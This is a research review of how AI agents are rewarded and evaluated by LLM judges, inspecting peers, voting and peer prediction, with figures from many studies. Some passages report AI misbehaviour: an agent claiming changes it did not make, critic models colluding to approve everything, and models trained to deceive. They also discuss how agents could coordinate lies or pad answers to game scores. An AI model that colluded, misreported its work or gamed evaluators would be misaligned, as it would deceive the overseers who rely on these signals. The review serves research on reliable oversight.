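A judge that makes many errors can still be useful if it favours better attempts on average. Li, Hu and Wang trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to plan tool calls, while an untrained copy of the model wrote the final answers. On 855 questions with known answers, the system got 44.4% right after learning from a stronger model's examples, and 51.6% after reinforcement learning on a judge's scores for its tool use. An agent trained on judgments of the final answers got 45.2% right.

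This is good evidence for the judge because the test compared answers with references that the judge never had. But the reward also included fixed penalties for repeated and faulty tool calls, so the judge may not account for the whole gain.

Yue and colleagues also tested their 4-billion-parameter agent on an external benchmark that a program scores. After reinforcement learning, the agent made 58.0% of the required calls correctly, up from 43.5%. Its task completion rate rose from 20% to 24%, which is only two more of the 50 tasks. Their reward likewise combined the judge's verdicts with several fixed rules.

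### Inferring the state of a missing database

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use a method called proxy state-based evaluation to try to keep the main advantage of a final-state check without building the database. A developer first writes a scenario with the customer's goal, the starting records and the required final state. For example, if a customer with a valid bank card wants to add $100 to an account, the required state is a balance $100 higher.

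Language models then play the customer and the tools. After each tool call, another model reads the full transcript so far and writes down what a real database would now contain. It changes a database entry only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge compares this inferred database state and the agent's messages with the scenario, and decides whether the agent completed the goal, the agent made an error, or the simulated customer made an error.

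The researchers used 157 scenarios for training and 51 for testing, with ten attempts at each. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate attempts that the judge had accepted. The table shows the results on the test scenarios.

| Source of the accepted attempts | Goals completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 65.64% |
| The model's own attempts | 67.11% |
| Attempts by a larger Qwen model | 70.87% |
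| Attempts by GPT-5 | 77.34% |

Training on its own accepted attempts raised the model's success rate by only 1.47 points. That is seven or eight more successes in 510 test attempts, which could easily be chance. Training on GPT-5's accepted attempts helped much more, but there the judge only filtered a stronger model's work, keeping 1,209 of 1,570 attempts. The researchers did not test whether training on all 1,570 would have worked as well.

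The same kind of judge also scored the test, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Chuang and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and in all the simulated roles. The model trained on GPT-5's attempts still improved, from 64.59% to 79.96%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge, although it wasn't confirmed by a human or against a real database.

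The paper reports more than 90% agreement between the judges and people, but agreement was lower on goal completion. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the paper reports that both experts and the judge agreed 94.7% of the time on invented facts and 82.7% of the time on goal completion. Neither percentage matches a whole number of conversations out of 50, so the paper probably calculated agreement differently from how it describes.

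People also checked the inferred state at 50 points during conversations and found it correct in 92% of them. In the simulation, however, the tools read from the inferred state, so there is no separate database to check it against. In a live system, a payment tool might report success before the bank rejects the transfer, and the method would record money that never arrived. The method saves the work of building the software, but people still have to write the required outcome for every scenario.

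### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Bodhwani and colleagues raise the main objection to these agreement figures, that a judge can agree closely with people who are poor at recognising success. They asked three people to rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench without knowing the outcomes. The panel rated 40 as satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7), but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed the benchmark's own checks. The failure rate across the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict whether the agent had done the task.

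Two model judges' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, high enough that both would have passed the usual test of agreement with people.

In one conversation, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to the same purple shirt. The agent said it had made the changes, and the customer left satisfied, but one order was unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. In another test, the researchers stopped an agent after six steps, so it never completed a task. Its average rating was 4.64, higher than most of the working versions received.

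The result depends partly on what the panel was asked. The instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, and they warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The panel also saw only the messages that a customer would see. The people who labelled Beechey and colleagues' phone tasks instead reviewed the whole attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. The objection is strongest against rewards based on customers' ratings or on a judge trained to predict them.

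### Better evidence and better criteria

Defenders of judges can reply that a judge should see what the agent did and assess whether it finished the task. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested such a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the tool calls and the customer's goal. Its scoring prioritised policy compliance and task resolution over politeness. The rates below are calculated from the study's published counts.

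| Rater | Sample | Accepted among successes | Accepted among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel, rating satisfaction | 150 conversations | 27% | 27% |
| Judge with tool calls and policy | The same 150 | 52% | 35% |
| Judge with tool calls and policy | About 3,700, from 25 agents | 53% | 20% |

Unlike the panel, the judge separated successes from failures. In the large sample, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. The improvement was much smaller in the panel's 150 conversations, where 47.6% of those the judge accepted had failed, compared with 57.3% overall. That sample included deliberately weakened agents and difficult customers. An agent in training also produces many flawed attempts, so the result from this sample may better indicate how such a judge would perform as a source of reward.

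The comparison can't show whether the evidence or the criteria caused the difference, because the judge had both. Beechey and colleagues separated the two more clearly. When their judge saw only the final state of an English phone task, its F1 was 0.78, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 17% of failures. When it saw every screenshot and action, its F1 rose to 0.87. Marking where the agent had tapped raised F1 to 0.91 and cut the share of failures accepted to about 10%.

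More instructions did not reliably help. Asking the judge to infer the purpose of each action and summarise each change, on top of the marks, lowered its F1 to 0.89 in English. In Chinese, the same combination scored 0.80, below the 0.82 the judge scored with no additions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) develops criteria more systematically, by learning them from attempts that an exact check has already graded. The judge can then score new attempts where running the check would be too expensive or unsafe, so a few external checks could support many judgements.

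The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes SmartSnap, which trains agents to take screenshots that prove they finished, so the judge can examine a few relevant images. It also describes ZeroGUI, which accepts an attempt only if several queries to the judge all agree. Requiring agreement should remove the judge's occasional mistakes, but it can't remove those the judge makes every time.

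Bodhwani and colleagues found that different judges tend to share their mistakes. Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 agents almost as the benchmark's checks did, with a correlation of 0.94, and it chose wrongly in under 1% of pairs where the agents clearly differed in ability. When two agents had nearly equal success rates, however, it scored the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs. Averaging the scores of four judges from two companies also gave 27 wrong choices. Developers comparing successive versions of one agent will mostly face close pairs like these.

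A judge with better evidence can still get an individual task wrong. The judge that read the tool calls gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although the record showed that one of the agent's 13 calls was wrong. But in a mathematics tutoring session, it caught an error that the human rater missed. The tutor said that 11 players who each pass to every other player three times make 165 passes, when the answer is 330. The human rater gave the session 10 out of 10, and the judge gave it 1 out of 7.

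## The case for a peer agent that inspects, scores or votes

A peer agent can open the terminal, which the judge in *OpenComputer* saw only in part. It can also read the files, run the program or look up the customer's account, so it doesn't have to rely on the other agent's description of the work.

A peer can also improve alongside the agent it checks. As training lets the agent attempt harder tasks, a judge that never changes may become less able to assess them, whereas a peer in training might keep up. Developers can use peers even on tasks that nobody has labelled.

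Researchers have used peers in three ways. In inspection, a peer examines the finished work with its own tools. In scoring, peers criticise and grade each other's answers. In voting, a peer answers the same question, and the agent earns a reward for agreeing with it. The inspection studies used agents that use tools, but the main experiments on scoring and voting used models that only answer questions, so those experiments are less direct evidence about agents.

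### Inspection: opening the files

Researchers at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university, proposed using agents to inspect other agents' work in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (October 2024, not the 2026 survey of the same name). They gave three coding systems 55 software tasks with 365 written requirements. One task asked for a script that hides text in images, and one of its requirements was that the images be 1080p and saved in a particular folder. For each requirement, the judge agent mapped the project's files, found the relevant ones, read them and gave a verdict without running the code.

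Three experts checked the same requirements separately. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of them, so the three debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often each judge matched that consensus on the work of one system, OpenHands.

| Judge | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Rejecting every requirement | 57% |
| A model without file tools | 60% |
| An agent with file tools | 90% |
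| Individual experts | 78% to 90% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 94% |

The first row, calculated from the share of requirements that the experts found unmet, shows that the model without tools was barely better than a judge that rejected everything. The agent did as well as the best expert, even though only the experts had helped to form the consensus.

Most of the improvement came from finding the right files. Agreement rose from 65% to 76% when the judge could map the project, to 82% when it could read files, and to 90% when it could locate the relevant ones. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts lowered agreement, because one mistake led to others.

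Evaluation by the agent cost $30.58 and took about two hours. The experts took 86.5 hours, which the researchers priced at $1,297.50, assuming $15 an hour, probably too low for specialists. The model without tools cost almost as much as the agent, $29.63, but finished in 11 minutes. None of these figures includes the work of writing the 365 requirements, the main outside information the judge received.

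### Better at recognising success than failure

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests inspection on a wider range of work. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories, covering web research, file systems, databases and office documents. For everything except web research, the researchers replay the agent's actions to recreate the state it left behind, and the judge then explores that state with tools.

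Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so a cheaper model with tools may match a stronger one without them.

As with other judges, F1 hides the errors that matter most in training. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates on five kinds of task.

| Task | Failures accepted, reading only | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, reading only | Successes rejected, with tools |
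|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step web research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| File system | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Database | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Word documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Tools made DeepSeek much better at recognising successful work, but it still accepted about half of the failed file-system attempts. If an agent succeeded in 10 of 100 such attempts, this judge would accept about 9 of the successes and 44 of the failures, so more than four-fifths of the rewards would go to failures. GPT-5 mini improved more on some tasks, such as spreadsheets, where tools reduced the share of failed attempts it accepted from 37% to 9%.

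Most of the remaining errors happened after the judge had inspected the evidence. In the file-system tasks, 93% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from the right evidence. One task was to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each file behind. The judge found those copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's reading as "defensible and consistent".

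In another task, an agent had to repair a program in which one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changed something unrelated, and the peer agent judging the repair read the whole file but never checked the layer's size. The judge had to diagnose the fault itself, whereas a test would have encoded the right answer.

Giving DeepSeek more turns to explore raised its scores. More reasoning raised scores less consistently. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Tools can even lower scores, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file-system tasks when it had them.

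The judges received the task request and a recreated environment but no correct end state. Shi and colleagues used labels only to evaluate the judges. They also removed ambiguous tasks, unstable screens and fast-changing web content, which an inspector would encounter in ordinary work. Both studies show how well a peer can judge, but neither trained an agent on the peer's verdicts, so they don't show what an agent would learn from them.

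### Scoring: solvers against critics

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained models on peers' verdicts. They started with four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and 2,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science. One copy proposes a solution, one looks for mistakes in it, and one reads the solution and the criticism and gives a score from 1 to 3. The system picks a copy at random for each step, so the same copy can fill several roles.

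A score of 3 means the solution is correct and the criticism fails. A score of 2 means the criticism found minor flaws, and 1 means it found a fatal one. If the score is *s*, the rewards are:

solver's reward = (*s* − 1)/2

critic's reward = (3 − *s*)/2

A score of 3 therefore gives the solver 1 and the critic 0, a score of 2 gives each 0.5, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The critic gains only what the solver loses, so neither benefits from automatic agreement. The scorer earns 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one, whichever side its score favours.

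One of the published examples asks for the length of a 22-gram copper wire 0.25 mm thick. The solver used a radius ten times too large and answered 49.14 cm, when the wire is about 50 metres long. The critic identified the wrong radius, but it also raised three false objections and gave 49.14 cm as the corrected answer. The scorer gave the solution a 1, citing an incorrect value of pi. The solver rightly received no reward, but the critic received full reward for a mostly wrong criticism, so training reinforced the whole criticism, including its errors.

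Xue and colleagues tested whether the opposed rewards were necessary. When they removed the scoring step and let critics approve solutions directly, the agents learned to approve everything, a form of collusion, and the average reward rose towards 1. When they removed the critics, the scorers became steadily harsher. Both versions did worse on average than the untrained model.

The full method produced modest gains. Averaged over seven benchmarks and five repeats of the evaluation, the untrained model scored 54.2%, a version trained on a program's verdicts 55.4%, and CoMAS 56.2%. The second version also learned through debate, so the source of the reward isn't the only difference. CoMAS helped more when several agents worked together in the AutoGen framework, where accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52.6% to 72.4%. But the untrained model scored 84.0% on the same questions when it worked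 alone.

Xue and colleagues also compared the peers' rewards with a program's verdicts during training. The share of peer-approved solutions that were correct rose from 39.5% at the start to 50.1% at the end, which they take as evidence that the rewards became more accurate. But that share would have risen even if the peers had approved solutions at random, because the models were also solving more questions (45.8% at the end, up from 38.4%). If the two sets of figures describe similar questions, the peers were approving about 29% of correct solutions and 24% of wrong ones by the end. This is a weak signal, but models can still learn from it if the errors are mostly random.

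The peers had no answer key, but people still supplied the scoring rules and chose the questions, keeping only the harder levels in mathematics and coding. Training four agents also took much more computation, generating 25.2 billion tokens (pieces of text) compared with 1.6 billion for one agent.

### Voting: rewarding agreement with a peer

Majority voting by a single model rewards the answer that model already gives most often. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority answer of a different model instead. Two models, A and B, each answer the same question several times. Each of A's answers earns 1 if it matches B's most common answer and 0 otherwise, and A's most common answer sets B's rewards in the same way.

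One of the training questions asks how many vertical asymptotes a curve has, and the answer is 2. Suppose each model samples eight answers:

| Model | Answers of 2 (right) | Answers of 1 (wrong) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | Wrong |
| B | 6 | 2 | Right |

If A learned from its own majority, training would reinforce its five wrong answers. Scored against B's majority instead, A's three right answers each get a GRPO advantage of about +1.3, and its wrong ones get −0.8. But B is scored against A's majority, which is wrong, so B's two wrong answers get about +1.7 each and its six right ones get −0.6. This step moves A towards the right answer and B away from it.

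Yang and colleagues work out which effect wins. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be the models' chances of answering correctly, and let *V*(*p*<sub>B</sub>) be the chance that B's majority is right. The average rate at which A's chance changes is:

*q*(*p*<sub>A</sub>) × (2*V*(*p*<sub>B</sub>) − 1)

The factor *q* is always positive and is largest when A's answers are evenly split. A therefore improves if B's majority is right more than half the time, and gets worse otherwise. The same formula applies to B with the letters swapped.

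Suppose the table reflects the models' true chances of being right, 0.375 for A and 0.75 for B. B's majority answer would be right about 93% of the time and A's about 24%. At first, A would improve more than twice as fast as B declined. Once A passed 0.5, both would improve.

In general, both models end up always right if *p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> is greater than 1, and always wrong if it is less than 1. If B had also started at 0.375, the two would have agreed completely on the wrong answer. A poor partner can also cause a model to fail when it would have succeeded alone. A model that starts at 0.6 would reach the right answer by following its own majority, but with a partner at 0.3 it would end up wrong, because the sum is only 0.9.

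The analysis covers one question at a time and treats all wrong answers as identical. It also shows that voting works best when the models fail on different questions. Yang and colleagues therefore pair models from different companies and give one of them reworded questions. A later section covers how often models share errors.

They trained the models on competition mathematics and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The table shows average scores.

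| Model | Untrained | Own majority | Peer's majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Surprisingly, the peer's vote did better overall than the correct answers, but the scores have no error bars, so it is safer to conclude only that voting roughly matched labels here. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answers gave better results on five of the seven benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. The peer's vote had the higher average mainly because of one science test. It scored 31.3% on that test, while the version trained on correct answers scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, though, the peer's vote also did better in mathematics.

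Voting with a peer was also more stable. Models that learned from their own majority votes collapsed late in training. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about 22 points higher on a mathematics benchmark when they had learned from each other instead.

Another result supports the idea that a peer should improve alongside the agent. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8% when the smaller Qwen2.5-3B served as its teacher, and 57.4% when the two trained together. The smaller model also rose from 42.1% to 47.8% when they trained together.

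Yang and colleagues also report that their method beat CoMAS by an average of 4.0 points with half as many agents, although they took the CoMAS scores from the original CoMAS paper.

The reward uses no correct answers, but it does depend on other outside information. People wrote the questions, another model, DeepSeek-R1, reworded them, and a fixed program extracts each answer for comparison. Voting also needs answers short enough to match. Two agents handling the duplicate refund could in principle compare their final databases, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this. A model also earns full reward for matching a common mistake, a problem that peer prediction, covered in the next section, is meant to address.

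### Improving the agent and its evaluator together

*Agent-as-a-Judge* suggested in 2024 that an agent and its judge could improve each other in a cycle, but did not test the idea. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of it in which an Actor does the task and an Evaluator inspects the result with tools. Both roles use the same model. The method changes the written instructions, checklists and procedures they follow, but not the model's weights. When the task ends, it discards everything they learned.

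The process has three rounds, each with two attempts at the task:

1. The Evaluator inspects the attempts and records which requirements they meet, with evidence.
2. A selector picks the best attempt so far, which may come from an earlier round.
3. An editor uses the findings to propose new instructions for the Actor, the Evaluator or both.
4. In the next round, the system tests the proposals before keeping them.

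A fixed reviewer compares the old and new Evaluators' reports on the same attempts, and the new Evaluator passes only if its report wins regardless of which one the reviewer reads first. New instructions for the Actor are kept only if the attempt made with them is selected as the best, with clear support.

In one marketing task, the Actors missed a way to retrieve a contact sheet, but the Evaluator found it. Someone who only read the transcript might have believed that the sheet didn't exist. The editor then told the Actor how to retrieve the sheet and told the Evaluator to check any future claim that something was unavailable.

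Lin and colleagues tested the method on office workflows, banking conversations and professional documents. The first two columns of results show the share of tasks passed, and the last shows average quality.

| Method | Workflows (600 tasks) | Banking (97) | Documents (133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, fixed Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
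| Verify by Doing without tool inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

On workflows, more than half of the gain over one attempt came from making six attempts and picking the best. Letting the Evaluator evolve added only 1.6 points, less than the spread between runs, though it helped in all three sets of tasks. Benchmark scores were still clearly better on workflows and banking, but the search method also differed in that comparison.

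A separate test gives better evidence that the Evaluator improved. Lin and colleagues had its first and final versions choose from the same six attempts at each workflow task, and the final version's choices had a pass rate 4.6 percentage points higher. The method also rejected 89.3% of the proposed Actor changes that had made the work worse.

The Evaluator still made mistakes. In a finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing attempt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the Actor, Evaluator and reviewer may misread evidence in the same way.

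The process uses only the task request, its materials and what the tools reveal about the environment as outside information, with no benchmark score or reference answer to guide it. The researchers fix the reviewer and the rules for accepting changes. Repeated trials also need an environment that can be reset, so a shop couldn't try six versions of a refund on a customer's real account.

### Evolving evaluators with labels as an anchor

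*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses labels to decide when an evaluator may change. The system searches through versions of a codebase containing both the agents that do the work and those that evaluate it. An AI agent edits the code to produce new versions, and the models' weights stay fixed.

The search runs in stages. During each stage, one frozen evaluator scores all the workers, so the same standard applies to each. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on labelled examples. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it scored higher on the test. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing two standards would distort the ranking.

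On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the system evolved a code reviewer alongside a coder. The best coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without the reviewer and 68.8% for the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same reasoning effort. The benchmark's own tests also guided the search, so the reviewer supplemented an external check.

The results are less clear where no such tests exist. On mathematical proofs, a panel of three AI graders gave the evolved agent an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people. But one of the graders had evolved with the agent, and without that grader's scores the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The evolved agent also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of proofs compared with 55.0%.

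AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's scientific papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. One of those AI reviewers, from the comparison search, accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter such leniency in their own system, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers and agreed with 80% of the human decisions in the labelled data. But nobody had established that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good.

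This system uses much more outside information than Verify by Doing. It selects which evaluator takes over using past decisions to accept or reject papers, human grades for proofs, and records of accepted and rejected code. Lin and colleagues also ran an adapted version without labels on their workflow tasks. It passed 33.7% of them, compared with 31.2% when a fixed evaluator chose the best of six attempts.

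## Peer prediction: scoring answers without knowing the right one

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what other participants answered, rather than for matching them as majority voting does. An answer that everyone expected therefore earns little, and nobody has to know the right answer to do the scoring.

Peer prediction comes from economics. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser asked how a website could reward customers for honest ratings when it can't check the product.

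### Why paying for agreement fails

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. If a customer has a bad experience, the product is probably bad, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the website pays customers for matching the next rating, that first customer does better by falsely reporting a good experience.

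In Miller and colleagues' method, the website uses each customer's rating to predict the next one. The customer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the rating that came next.

| Customer's report | Website's prediction of a good next rating | Customer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 54% | −0.69 |
| Good (false) | 71% | −0.75 |

The false report makes the website too confident that the next rating will be good, so honesty scores higher on average.

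The website's operator needs to know how often good and bad products get each rating, which can be estimated from past ratings. Customers also need to share the operator's beliefs about this. A customer who knows something the operator doesn't may distort a rating to correct the prediction made from it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an economist on a grant panel can guess what the computer scientists will think and may adjust a report towards their view. An agent that has learned its peers' habits could do the same.

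### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One participant is the source, whose answer is scored, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer, as the website did in the original method.

The source's score is:

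sum over targets and experts of [log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)]

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.20 before seeing the source's answer. If the probability then rises to 0.50, the source's score is log(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92. If it falls to 0.15, the score is about −0.29.

To get these probabilities, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with answers from "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target). The expert then sees a new question and Alice's answer, and the software calculates the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, word by word. The software repeats the calculation without Alice's answers, and neither calculation requires the expert to decide who is right.

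The score differs from a reward for agreement. If the expert already gave the target's answer a probability of 0.95, a source that makes the expert certain of it adds only 0.05. A source can also earn a positive score when the target disagrees with it. For example, if the source explains that a curve has two vertical asymptotes, not three, because a factor cancels, the expert can see why a weaker participant might answer three. The weaker participant's answer helps the expert less in predicting the better answer.

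### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed. This means no participant can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's average score against a target equals the mutual information between their answers. Altering an answer without learning anything new can't increase this information.

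But other equilibria exist. If every participant gives the same stock answer to every question, no answer helps to predict another and everyone scores zero. A participant who starts answering honestly still scores zero, because the others' answers don't depend on the question. Participants could also all swap "yes" and "no". Their answers would predict one another just as well, so an expert that understood the swap would give them the same scores as honest participants.

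*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that whether lying lowers the payoff depends on how the scorer responds. Two workers see the same yes-or-no fact, and one reports the opposite. The payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.75 if the scorer keeps rewarding matches, but stays at 1.25 if it adapts to the new pattern. Qiu and colleagues' expert sees three earlier answers from each participant, so a capable expert might also learn to decode a consistent liar's answers.

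The theorem also assumes that each participant already has an honest answer to report, but finding one may take work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays and could coordinate on length or grammar without reading for quality. The researchers prove that when such easy-to-observe signals exist, no general-purpose rule that uses only the students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns everyone the highest reward. Agents that inspect a refund could likewise coordinate on the confident wording of the closing message without opening the account.

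Their alternative compares some of the grades a student gives with a teaching assistant's and gives a fixed reward for the rest. This needed fewer teaching assistant grades than combining such grades with peer prediction, and it gave a stronger guarantee of honesty. The result holds under conditions met by all the applicable peer-prediction methods they knew of.

Even the honest equilibrium doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model can honestly report a false answer, and if its peers make the same mistake, their answers may predict one another well.

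### When participants' beliefs differ

Models trained on different data won't share exactly the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem relaxes this condition by using many participants and experts, with beliefs drawn independently from the same population. A lie tailored to one expert's beliefs then gains little on average. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least:

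(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*)

*I* limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, and *L* limits how far their beliefs can differ. *ε* is the largest gain from lying that the guarantee allows, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers.

If *I* and *L* are both 1, *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.05 and each question has four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may still work, because these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. But the experiments used only a handful of participants, often with a single expert, so their results rest more on observation than on this theorem.

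### Restoring truthfulness in a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers instructed one copy to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters.

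They first fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy using direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs, each containing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question. This method makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair.

Training with peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than the same training with 1-to-10 ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge, about 50 times the expert's size. This is the best evidence that peer prediction can supply a useful training signal without labels.

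But the experiment's conditions favoured the method. Three of the four participants were honest, and the researchers fixed the pairs before training, so the model couldn't keep producing new answers to exploit the expert's weaknesses. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The method restored truthfulness that earlier training had removed, but the experiment provides little evidence that it teaches a model to answer questions it couldn't answer before.

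*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains several models towards their combined answer and measures how informative each response is about that answer. The method also needs no labels, but if the combined answer is wrong, it trains the models towards the wrong answer.

### Small experts, large judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

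The researchers compare the expert to a juror. An informant's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone. But a weak juror relies on it, so an honest informant helps a great deal and a dishonest one does obvious damage.

The results don't change steadily with the expert's size, though. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

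The researchers also measured how well each method's scores tracked correctness, using answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
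| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because the test compares a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. The largest judge still gave the best result, but the largest expert tended to favour wrong answers. A developer with a judge about as capable as the agent should probably ask the judge directly. Peer prediction is more attractive when the agent is much stronger than any trustworthy judge.

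The correlation between average scores and accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. The results vary enough that developers would be unwise to skip this step, so the method still needs some labels in practice.

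### When half the group deceives

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. They do not cover collusion, which *PROVE* (2026) observed among agents that check each other's work.

Qiu and colleagues ran a first test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert. Honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

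The researchers also tested participants from different model families and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Smaller experts again did better, so the method doesn't depend entirely on an honest majority whose answers resemble one another. The same pattern held for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

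These results leave a problem for training when every participant is a copy of the same policy, because an update that makes one copy deceptive can make them all deceptive.

### The cost in computing time

Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU hours (hours on one of the chips that run language models) to score two 8-billion-parameter participants on about 37,000 questions, using a 7-billion-parameter expert. That is 10 to 40 hours per participant, not much more than the 10 to 30 hours a judge of the same size took. The gap widens with larger groups because the number of source-target pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of participants.

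### From answers to actions

The experiments scored answers to questions, not actions in an environment. If two agents each attempted the duplicate refund, an expert could use one trajectory to predict the other. But both trajectories would contain the same order number, customer name and tool response format whether or not either agent issued the refund. These shared details could raise the score without being evidence of success.

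Long answers already raise a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues' participants typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words, and most of the score came from their reasoning rather than the final answer. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) warn in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* that a participant could increase this kind of score by adding details its peers are likely to include, even if they are useless.

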